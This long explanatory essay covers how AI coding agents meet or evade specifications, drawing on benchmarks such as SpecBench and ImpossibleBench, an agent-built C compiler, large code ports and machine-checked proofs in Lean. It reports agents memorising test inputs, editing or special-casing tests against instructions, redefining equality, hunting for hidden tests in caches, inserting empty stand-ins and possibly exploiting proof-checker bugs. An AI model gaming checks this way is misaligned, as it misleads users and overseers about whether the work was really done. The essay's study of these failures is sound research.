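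*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to build a compiler and instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. The benchmark has 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and tests that check each feature separately. A second set of tests, which the agent never sees, uses the features together. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both sets.

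Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates tended to be larger for weaker models and bigger programs. Among the worst tenth of results, it grew by roughly 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. For Claude Code, the average gap was between 43 and 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised repeated attempts.

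Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, the usual term for an AI system scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. That label seems too broad, because an agent that builds a table of answers has evaded the task, but one that builds two features that don't work together may have made a mistake. Someone who approved the visible tests and read no code can't tell the two apart, so some teams keep a set of scenarios hidden from the agent.

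*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates evasion from ordinary failure by changing tests so that they contradict the written task. For example, the task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which uses real issues from open-source projects. The instructions told the agent to follow the written task and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that followed these instructions could not pass, so every pass was a violation of them.

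GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks when the researchers altered one expected answer in each task, and 54% when they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one. It passed only 2.9% of the short LiveCodeBench problems with one altered answer. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to, or added a special case for the tested input. Others redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly.

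Zhong and colleagues also tried several remedies:

- **Clearer instructions.** On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under looser instructions to 1% when the researchers told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On SWE-bench, stricter instructions only reduced it from 66% to 54%.
- **Restricting access to the tests.** Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them kept legitimate performance up, though agents could still add special cases.
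- **A way out.** When agents could stop and flag the task for a human, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

The benchmark is deliberately artificial. In ordinary work, when a test contradicts the written request, the test may well be right, and following it could be sensible. But if the agent quietly makes the test pass, the user doesn't find out that her two instructions conflict, and only she can say which one she meant.

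These were models from 2025, but the behaviour has continued. *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) found current models searching a project's history for the answer. If that failed, they looked through installed packages and caches for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

### Patches that pass but maintainers would reject

Software can also pass genuine tests and still be unacceptable to its maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests. These came from five models' attempts at 95 SWE-bench issues, and the main analysis included only those that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

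METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection does not always mean a change is bad. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34%, for example, into 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

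Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's coding standards, and others because they broke other code or failed to fix the intended issue. In the latter cases the tests were incomplete, and a person reading the change noticed the problem. That makes it hard to accept the view in an O'Reilly essay that code review is an expensive way to find relatively minor problems.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. But it also favored them, because METR removed leftover debugging files and told maintainers not to demand new tests. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half should not be applied to current agents.

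Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests attached to a real pull request often check for one solution, so they may reject another that works equally well. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected change for only one issue. A user who approves a test should still ask whether it describes what she wants or just how one draft did it.

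For a newer benchmark, Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, recruited more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects to define what they would accept. *FrontierCode* (2026), an article by the software vendor Hyrax, reports that the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, met the standard on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. That figure is weak evidence of how models perform on routine work. But the benchmark does show that experienced maintainers can put some of what they look for into a specification if they take the time to spell it out.

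## A C compiler written by agents against existing tests

For some kinds of software, such as compilers for the programming language C, people had specified most of what the program must do long before any agent started work. C has an official standard, and programmers have been collecting tests for C compilers for decades. Mature compilers such as GCC can also show how a correct one behaves.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes what agents did with these advantages. Carlini, who also worked on ImpossibleBench, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch in Rust. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a bootable version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families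 of processor (x86, ARM and RISC-V). It could also compile the database SQLite and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried. The $20,000 covers the use of the model, but not Carlini's time or the decades of work behind the tests.

### Oversight without a supervisor

A short script ran each agent in a loop, starting a new session whenever one ended. The agent's instructions were to break the problem into small pieces, work out what to do next and keep going until the compiler was perfect. Nobody assigned tasks, and there was no coordinating agent. An agent claimed a task by putting a small text file, called a lock file, in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to pick another. After finishing, an agent merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the lock file.

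Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback around the agents. He thought the agents would solve the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect, so he watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes.

He also adapted the tests to the agents' weaknesses. Thousands of lines of results would have filled an agent's context with useless text, so the harness printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Agents also have no sense of time and would run tests for hours, so he added a quick option that ran 1% or 10% of the suite. Each agent always got the same sample, so it was easy to notice when something stopped working, and the samples varied between agents so that together they still covered everything.

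Carlini therefore oversaw the agents mostly by deciding what the machine should check. He did not debug alongside the agents or comment on the quality of their code. *Claude's C Compiler*, the notes published with the code, advises against using the code because nobody has validated it.

### Using GCC to find the faulty file

At first the work was easy to divide, because each agent could take a different failing test. Compiling the Linux kernel was harder to divide because it is one enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

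Carlini used GCC as an oracle. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files built with the new compiler. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again to narrow down which ones were causing the failure. Agents could then work on different files and fix different bugs at the same time.

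This kind of search takes few attempts. The Linux 6.9 build in *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent comparison, had 2,844 C files. If a single file caused the failure and each attempt ruled out half the remaining files, finding it would take at most 12 attempts. In practice, some files worked separately and failed only in pairs, so Carlini needed a further search to find those.

A reference program saves a lot of specification work because nobody has to write down the expected result for each case. It can supply an answer even for inputs no test author thought of, if people trust it and want the new program to behave the same way.

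### Does the compiler work beyond its tests?

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, studied the code and its history. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) compares the compiler to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He thinks compilers suit agents because their parts are cleanly separated and the feedback is clear, since a program either compiles and runs correctly or doesn't. The agents had no internet access, but Lattner believes that Claude had learned from the code of LLVM and GCC in training and had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust, another advantage that most software projects lack.

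Lattner also saw signs that the agents had aimed to pass tests rather than build something general. His examples include a crude code generator, a parser that gets some unusual cases wrong, and a shortcut for system headers, the files that describe a computer's standard functions to C programs. Instead of reading these files properly, the compiler apparently contained hard-coded versions of the parts needed for its tests. He concluded that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite.

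Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, goes further. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) writes that the compiler is optimised for passing tests, not for correctness, and "will not generalize". He uses this to argue for mathematical proof. An early failure seemed to support him. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the "hello world" example in the project's own instructions failed on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, because the compiler looked for two standard headers in the wrong places.

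John Regehr provided better evidence using two of his research group's compiler-testing tools, Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs. With Csmith, a tester compiles each program with two compilers and checks whether the results behave alike. YARPGen computes in advance what its programs should print. Neither tool requires a person to write expected answers. Regehr (2026) reports that in initial tests, the new compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. One bug involved negative constants. In C, negating 8 as an unsigned 32-bit number should give 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat the result as an ordinary −8.

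Regehr then reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 new programs from each tool and found no further mistranslations. He had thought it quite possible that the compiler was too specialised to its original tests to be repaired this way.

This counts against de Moura's prediction, though he was right that the tests had missed serious faults. The compiler's design was general enough that a few small repairs made it correct on the kinds of program that Regehr's tools generate. Those tools cover only part of C, and Regehr says the fixes seem to work but he doesn't know whether they are good in any other sense.

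Compilers written by people also have bugs of this kind. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduced Csmith, which the team had used to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. But bugs in mature compilers mostly come from sophisticated optimisations, whereas Regehr describes the bugs in Claude's compiler as the mistakes of someone who had not read the C standard carefully.

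### What the tests left out

The C standard also requires compilers to report certain errors in programs. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* found that the new compiler matched GCC's results on a wide range of valid programs. The paper then tested both compilers on six programs with deliberate mistakes. GCC flagged all six, and Claude's compiler flagged two. It accepted without warning a function call with too many arguments and a variable defined twice with different values.

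Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness when they ran SpecBench's hidden tests on the compiler. They blame the main test suite, more than 900 programs from the GCC project, for checking only valid inputs. Derek Jones, who has written several industrial compilers, offers another explanation in *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026): models rarely see invalid code, because they learn mostly from published code, which compiles. Both explanations could be true, but the missing tests are easier to fix. Jones points to a free collection of tests, covering the 80 relevant clauses of the standard, that Carlini could have added.

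Zhao and colleagues describe the compiler as built under continuous human supervision and conclude that even careful human guidance did not prevent the gap. But Carlini reports that the agents worked with nobody present, so the case is weak evidence of what close supervision would have caught. The C standard already required compilers to reject invalid programs, so the case does show that a good specification is not enough if the tests enforce only part of it.

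The compiler's output was also slow. Carlini reports that even with all optimisations on, it was less efficient than GCC's output with all optimisations off. In *CCC vs GCC*, SQLite gave correct answers when built with either compiler, but a set of database operations took 10.3 seconds with the unoptimised GCC build and more than two hours, 737 times as long, with the build from Claude's compiler.

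That figure is misleading as a general measure, because a single query took nearly all of the two hours. The remaining operations were roughly ten times slower. The comparison attributes the extreme query to each step being several times slower, with the slowdown compounding over a billion steps. But if every step takes four times as long, so does the whole query, however many steps there are. GCC's version also finished the query in 0.047 seconds, far too fast for a billion steps. More likely, a compiler fault made one version of SQLite choose a very slow way of searching for the answer. A test that compares only the answers would miss such a fault.

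Regehr, in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), suspects that the compiler's output was slow because nothing in the testing loop measured its speed. He would have counted the instructions each compiled program executes and compared the count with GCC's. Carlini had put one agent in charge of making the output efficient, but without a measurement this evidently wasn't enough. Jones found code for one standard optimisation, which avoids calculating the same expression twice, but in his tests the compiler never performed it.

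Other failures occurred even though the goal was clear. To start on an x86 machine, Linux needs some 16-bit code that fits within 32 kilobytes. The agents' version exceeded 60 kilobytes, and Carlini could not get them to fix it, so the compiler calls GCC for this part. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and his demonstration used GCC's. In *CCC vs GCC*, the new compiler processed every C file in the kernel without an error, but the build failed at linking with 40,784 errors.

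Implementation was the bottleneck in the 16-bit case, since the size limit was explicit and easy to check. It had also held back earlier models, even though the C standard and the public test suites were available to all of them. Carlini had used the same project to test the whole Claude 4 series. Opus 4.5 was the first model whose compiler could pass large test suites, but it still could not compile any large real project.

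Carlini judged the Rust code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. He had asked one agent to criticise the design and another to remove duplicated code. Regehr knows of no good automatic oracle for software architecture and thinks people still have to direct architectural work.

### Later rewrites of existing software

Stronger models have since rebuilt many other programs from a reference. MirrorCode, a benchmark by the research groups Epoch AI and METR, gives agents an existing program's documentation, some example tests and the ability to run the program, but not its source code. The rebuilt program must produce exactly the same output as the original. As in SpecBench, agents never see some of the tests, about a third on average according to Epoch AI. *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251 and passed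 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI and METR estimate that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks.

In mid-2026 that model led the benchmark with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but every model still failed the most complex tasks. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). Models have probably seen some of the original programs in training, but they also rebuilt several with no sign of memorisation.

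Results depend heavily on the conditions. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) set a similar challenge, and none of nine models fully rebuilt any program. MirrorCode's agents have unusually large budgets and can score their work against the visible tests as they go, which may explain part of the difference.

The most detailed account of a rewrite in real use concerns Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and up to 64 agents at a time. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in 2025. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

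Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. They contained more than a million individual checks. Two further agents reviewed each change, seeing only the change itself and looking for reasons it was wrong. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original and watched the process for misunderstandings. When he asked for every part to compile, for example, the agents put empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile. He had the reviewing agents reject such workarounds.

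The Rust version passed the whole suite on all six platforms, and Sumner confirmed that no tests had been skipped. Users and developers still found 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves it out of release versions, so the file was never added. The port also copied at least one mistake from the Zig code, a risk whenever the existing program defines what counts as correct.

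GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot coding assistant more gradually. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says the project produced 800,000 lines of Rust and would have been unaffordable before agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), it took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with human review and regular releases throughout.

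Existing tests are less adequate for a service that already has many customers, because customers come to rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes this problem in the system that connects customers' software to Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the new core in about a week, but the company then had to show that it behaved like the old one. Anthropic used the old system as the reference, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences.

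## A compression library with machine-checked proofs

Bun's move to Rust passed more than a million checks, but people later found 19 regressions. Formal verification covers every input, and a computer checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it.

### How a proof checker works

In a proof assistant, people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Lean, a proof assistant de Moura started in 2013, is also a programming language, so a program and the theorems about it can be written in the same file.

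ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives a small example from a decompressor for the Zstandard format. One type of block contains a single byte that the decompressor has to repeat. The program therefore takes the first byte of the block, which would be a mistake if the block were empty. Many languages check for this while the program runs. Lean also accepts a proof that it cannot happen, which in outline goes:

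1. The program has read exactly as many bytes as the block's content size.
2. For this type of block, the content size is always 1.
3. The program has therefore read one byte, so a first byte exists.

A part of Lean called the kernel checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. It is only a few thousand lines long, and there are independently written versions of it. The tools that search for proofs are much larger, but a mistake in them does no harm as long as the kernel rejects the bad proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) makes the same point about language models: if one hallucinates nonsense, the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again.

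Someone who wants to rely on the result still has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, but can skip the proof. She should also use Lean to list the assumptions behind the proof, since an author can leave a gap or assume something false.

### What proof used to cost

The standard example of how much work such proofs take is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C. Proving them correct took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, which Kleppmann calculates as 23 lines of proof and half a day of work per line of code. He argues that for most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would, and that users bear much of the cost of bugs anyway.

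According to ImperialViolet, the seL4 team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. At that ratio, Amdahl's law gives an 11-fold speedup if proofs take no time.

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. The difficulty would then move to the specification, because people would still have to know whether the proved properties were the ones they cared about. He thinks writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura likewise expects specification to become the core of engineering. He suggests making it easier by using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one.

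The second meaning of "remove duplicates" is to drop every number that occurs more than once. For each number, a simple program can scan the whole list, count how often the number occurs, and keep it if the count is 1. On a list of 100,000 numbers this takes 10 billion comparisons. An agent could write a faster version that counts all the numbers in one pass, then prove that the two programs always give the same result.

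The simple program gives exactly one answer for each input, so it also excludes [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4], which Lahiri's contract allowed. But it settles details the user may not care about, such as the order of the results, and somebody still has to choose between the two meanings.

There is good evidence that proof has become much cheaper. ImperialViolet describes a function its author wrote to build a decoding table for Zstandard. Several models proved four demanding properties of it in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The author had to read one part of the standard half a dozen times to understand the format. However, the function is small, and the models had to change its code to make the proofs work. An attempt to prove hand-optimised machine instructions equivalent to Lean code succeeded only for tiny functions.

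The time saving was smaller on a larger project. In a June 2026 talk, Lean (2026) described how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify a safety check in the programming language Move. The 39,000 lines took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five or six months without AI. Claude handled the routine parts, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

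### What Claude proved about lean-zip

De Moura's main example is lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib, the C library that many programs use to compress data. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude do the conversion with little guidance. Claude had no special training in theorem proving.

Claude first wrote a readable version of zlib in Lean, including DEFLATE, its core compression method. This version passed the library's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it. When de Moura wrote his essay, work had also begun on a faster version and a proof that it matched the readable one, so the readable version served as a specification, as he recommends.

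The main theorem is that if lean-zip compresses any data smaller than 1 GB, at any compression level, and then decompresses the result, it returns exactly the original data.

The 1 GB limit comes from Claude's proof, not from compression itself. The proof required some upper bound, and 1 GB was large enough to complete it. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. By the June talk, the theorem had changed so that the decompressor's caller sets a maximum output size, and the guarantee covers any data within it.

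### A compressor that changes nothing

Suppose the compressor returns its input unchanged, and so does the decompressor. For any data x,

decompress(compress(x)) = decompress(x) = x

The theorem holds even though no file ever gets smaller. It would also hold for a compressor that writes every file out twice, as long as the decompressor discards the second copy. The theorem guarantees that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. It does not require the two functions to save space, follow the zlib format or read files compressed by other programs.

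Claude proved similar theorems for DEFLATE on its own and for gzip, another format that uses it. The do-nothing pair satisfies those too. An ordinary test would catch it, because the do-nothing decompressor, given a file that zlib has compressed, returns the compressed bytes. If the test suite included such files, it checked whether the decompressor can read zlib's output, which the main theorem does not guarantee.

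A theorem about the format can also rule out a compressor that copies its input unchanged. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a guide for coding agents, describes proofs for a DEFLATE compressor that resemble lean-zip's, though it doesn't name the project. The proofs rely on intermediate theorems that the output has the bit structure DEFLATE requires, which a copy of an arbitrary file would lack. But such theorems need careful reading. One of them, as printed in the guide, is that the output consists of some content followed by fewer than eight bits of padding. Every file satisfies this, because the whole file can count as the content, with no padding.

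A better specification for a compressor is that a standard decompressor must recover the original data from the compressor's output. This follows the DEFLATE standard. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* explains that the standard mainly describes decompression and accepts any compressed data that decompresses correctly. But the standard is written in English, so somebody has to check that the formal description of a decompressor matches it. Senjak (2018) had this problem with an earlier verified version of DEFLATE. No proof could establish that the formal description was right, so Senjak tested it on a well-known collection of files.

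No lossless compressor can meet a requirement that the output always be smaller than the input. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have to share a compressed version, and the decompressor could not tell which to return. Users want the compressor to shrink the files they actually have, and measuring it on such files is a better way to check this than proving a theorem.

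### 105 million attempts to break it

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer used Claude to fuzz lean-zip in April 2026. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up if it learned that the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers made 105,823,818 attempts over about 19 hours and found no memory faults, such as reading beyond the end of an array, in the verified code.

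That result is impressive, but the main theorem explains only part of it. The theorem applies to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, while fuzzers mostly try damaged or malicious files. Lean's type system prevents many memory faults even without a proof that decompression reverses compression. The fuzzers also tested for crashes and memory errors, so they could easily have missed incorrect output.

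They did find two faults outside the proofs. One was in the parser that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. If a 156-byte ZIP file listed its contents as several exabytes, the parser would try to allocate that much memory and crash. An attacker could use this to shut down a service that opens other people's files. The ordinary unzip program avoids the problem by comparing the listed size with the size of the file.

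This was a missing specification. A programmer could have written down the rule lean-zip needed in a minute, but nobody had. Lutz found the same kind of omission on Voyager and Galileo, where programs often lacked a check that incoming data were reasonable. In the *lean-zip* documentation, kim-em mentions another gap. While lean-zip unpacks an archive, someone else on the same computer could replace a newly created folder with a link to a different location. A theorem about bytes cannot rule this out, because the replacement depends on what other programs are doing.

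The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. The runtime reserves n + 24 bytes to store n bytes of data. It computes this sum in 64 bits, so the result starts again at 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23, and the runtime reserves 23 bytes but may copy far more data into them.

No additional theorem about lean-zip would have prevented this. The runtime is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work for the guarantee to hold but that the proof doesn't cover. The trusted computing base also includes Lean's kernel and compiler, the operating system, and the hardware.

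A similar pattern appeared in 2011, when researchers used Csmith to test CompCert, a C compiler with machine-checked proofs. As kirancodes.me recounts, they found no bugs in the verified stages that optimise programs, but found some in the unverified front end, which reads the source code. This is stronger evidence for proof than the lean-zip experiment, because Csmith compares results and can detect wrong answers from programs that run without crashing.

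### Correct code with the wrong specification

In February 2026, Cryspen and the security firm Symbolic Software disagreed publicly about what "verified" meant. Cryspen had advertised its cryptographic library, libcrux, as formally verified and offering "the highest level of assurance". Symbolic Software reported several bugs and challenged that description in *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026).

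A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that the guarantees covered only the verified modules and that Cryspen was making its documentation more precise. He traced two recent bugs to unverified code, one of them to a fallback he had written himself for certain processors. He said nobody had found a bug in the verified code, but acknowledged that the specifications of an older library, HACL*, had twice turned out to contain errors in nine years of use.

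Symbolic Software then examined the verified parts. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* describes three errors:

- **A wrong constant in a specification.** To round a division to the nearest whole number, one adds half the divisor before dividing. The specification for decompressing a value added half of 3,329, the divisor in a neighbouring function. For one setting, it turned 0 into 832 when the answer should be 0.
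- **A missing step in another specification.** It added two quantities in different mathematical representations without first converting one of them.
- **A false theorem.** According to this theorem, values that can be as large as 4,095 always fit in a single bit.

In all three cases the running code was correct. Bhargavan's claim holds if it means that no verified module was known to give users a wrong answer. But the default build accepted proofs in the relevant modules without checking them, and no automatic process ever turned on full checking. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module with the false theorem as fully verified. Symbolic Software was right about this, which matters to anyone who relies on the proofs instead of reading the code.

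A complete check would presumably have failed, because the code and the specifications disagreed. This supports de Moura's argument that attempting a proof exposes wrong assumptions, but the attempt can't expose a mistake that the code and the specification share. If an agent wrote its program from the faulty rounding rule, the program would also turn 0 into 832, and the proof would succeed.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's later paper on the dispute, reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed considerably in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they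 checked the proofs automatically.

One of the bugs Bhargavan acknowledged was in an unverified wrapper that connected libcrux to code from HACL*. De Moura argues that verified components will fit together safely if each has a proof against a shared specification. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* explains that this is still difficult because researchers have produced dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of things like the C language and computer memory, and proofs from different frameworks rarely combine.

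### A false proof that Lean accepted

According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the proof, but it was invalid.

Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem to a bug in the kernel, and de Moura's team had a fix within an hour of the report. When the kernel processed one kind of definition, it dropped certain unused arguments without checking them. An invalid expression in one of those arguments could lead to a contradiction, from which any statement follows. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), the public advisory of 2 August, demonstrated this with a proof that 0 = 1, which produced no warning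 in Lean's list of assumptions.

Brossard concluded that rechecking with an independent kernel had not been sufficient. De Moura defends the practice in his own account, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nanoda did check the arguments that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week earlier. The false proof needed both bugs and an out-of-date copy of nanoda, so the second checker made the forgery harder but did not prevent it.

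An honest author would be unlikely to trigger the bug, because doing so required running a program inside Lean that sent a definition straight to the kernel. An agent whose only goal is to get a proof accepted is more worrying. Some agents in ImpossibleBench redefined equality to pass a test, which is similar to forging a proof. De Moura had written in his essay that "a proof cannot be gamed", but after the Collatz episode, Brossard reports, he warned that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

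A week earlier, Lean (2026) had fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a disagreement between the logical definition of a text-handling function and its compiled version. This time the list of assumptions did show that the proof relied on the compiler. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle, the proof assistant behind seL4, has had such bugs too, so Lean is not unusually unreliable.

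These failures weaken the claim that nobody has to trust the author of a proof, but most of it still holds. People can run old proofs through a repaired kernel without reading them, as Brossard recommends. Finding a missing requirement in old software takes far more human attention.

### When everyone already agrees on the statement

Proof checkers are more useful in mathematics because the statement usually exists before anyone looks for the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic has produced a complete Lean proof of it, 13 million lines long. Hardly anyone could read that much, but the theorem is one line long, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than 350 years.

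AI systems using Lean have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They had to find the proofs, but not work out what the people who posed the problems wanted. People can also use Lean to check a theorem without following every argument for it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his proofs, which he still slightly doubted. According to Lean, the team that confirmed the proof never fully understood it.

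Lean-zip had no such agreed statement. Somebody had to choose the theorems, and the most natural one did not require any compression. Claude wrote most of the code and the proofs, so writing them was not the limiting step. The weak points were the properties nobody had stated and the software lean-zip runs on. Zlib was also a favourable case because, as de Moura acknowledges, it has a clear published standard and is simpler than a database or a system spread across many computers.

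For other software, people may disagree about what the specification should say. De Moura gives the examples of a voting system and a medical device, where a specification reflects people's values as well as logic, and somebody has to decide what counts as correct. He suggests that AI could explain formal specifications in plain language to people who cannot read them. Kleppmann expects models to translate both ways between formal specifications and plain language, and considers the risk of losing some of the meaning manageable.

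## Formal specifications written by AI models

Models can draft formal specifications in addition to code and proofs like those Claude wrote for lean-zip. The hard part is telling whether a draft specification is right.

### Sound and complete specifications

A formal specification for a single function usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the function must handle, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs for those inputs. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects wrong behaviour. A specification that accepts everything is sound but useless, because it rejects no wrong behaviour.

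A tool can estimate both properties from tests, even before any code exists:

1. It checks the specification against each test's input and correct output. If the specification rejects any of these pairs, it is unsound.
2. It alters the correct outputs, for instance by adding a small number to an integer or turning true into false, and counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects.

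The estimate of completeness is then

completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried

Lahiri gives an example in which GPT-4 had to specify a function that finds the common elements of two lists. Its Dafny specification required that every number in the result be in both lists and that no number appear twice in the result. Expert reviewers rated this specification "strong".

For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3], which the specification accepts. Suppose a tool tries four altered results:

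| Altered result | Accepted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 4] | No | 4 is not in the first list |
| [2, 2] | No | 2 appears twice |
| [2] | Yes | Nothing requires 3 to appear |
| [] | Yes | Nothing requires any number to appear |

The specification rejects two of the four, so its completeness is 0.5. A function that always returned an empty list would meet it, and a proof checker would confirm this. GPT-4 should have written "if and only if" instead of "implies". With that correction, a number is in the result exactly when it is in both lists, and the specification rejects all four.

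The estimate depends on which alterations the tool tries. If it had only replaced numbers with ones outside the lists, the faulty specification would have scored 1. The corrected version still accepts [3, 2], and only the user knows whether order matters.

Lahiri introduced these measures in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), which used three tests per problem and up to five altered outputs per test. With a few exceptions, specifications that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below. The measures also exposed three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that the human reviewers had missed.

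Testing a specification only on outputs can miss a bad precondition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote several specifications for a simple requirement: given any integer x, return any larger integer y. They tested each specification on correct and wrong outputs, and separately checked whether its precondition allowed the inputs −1, 0 and 1.

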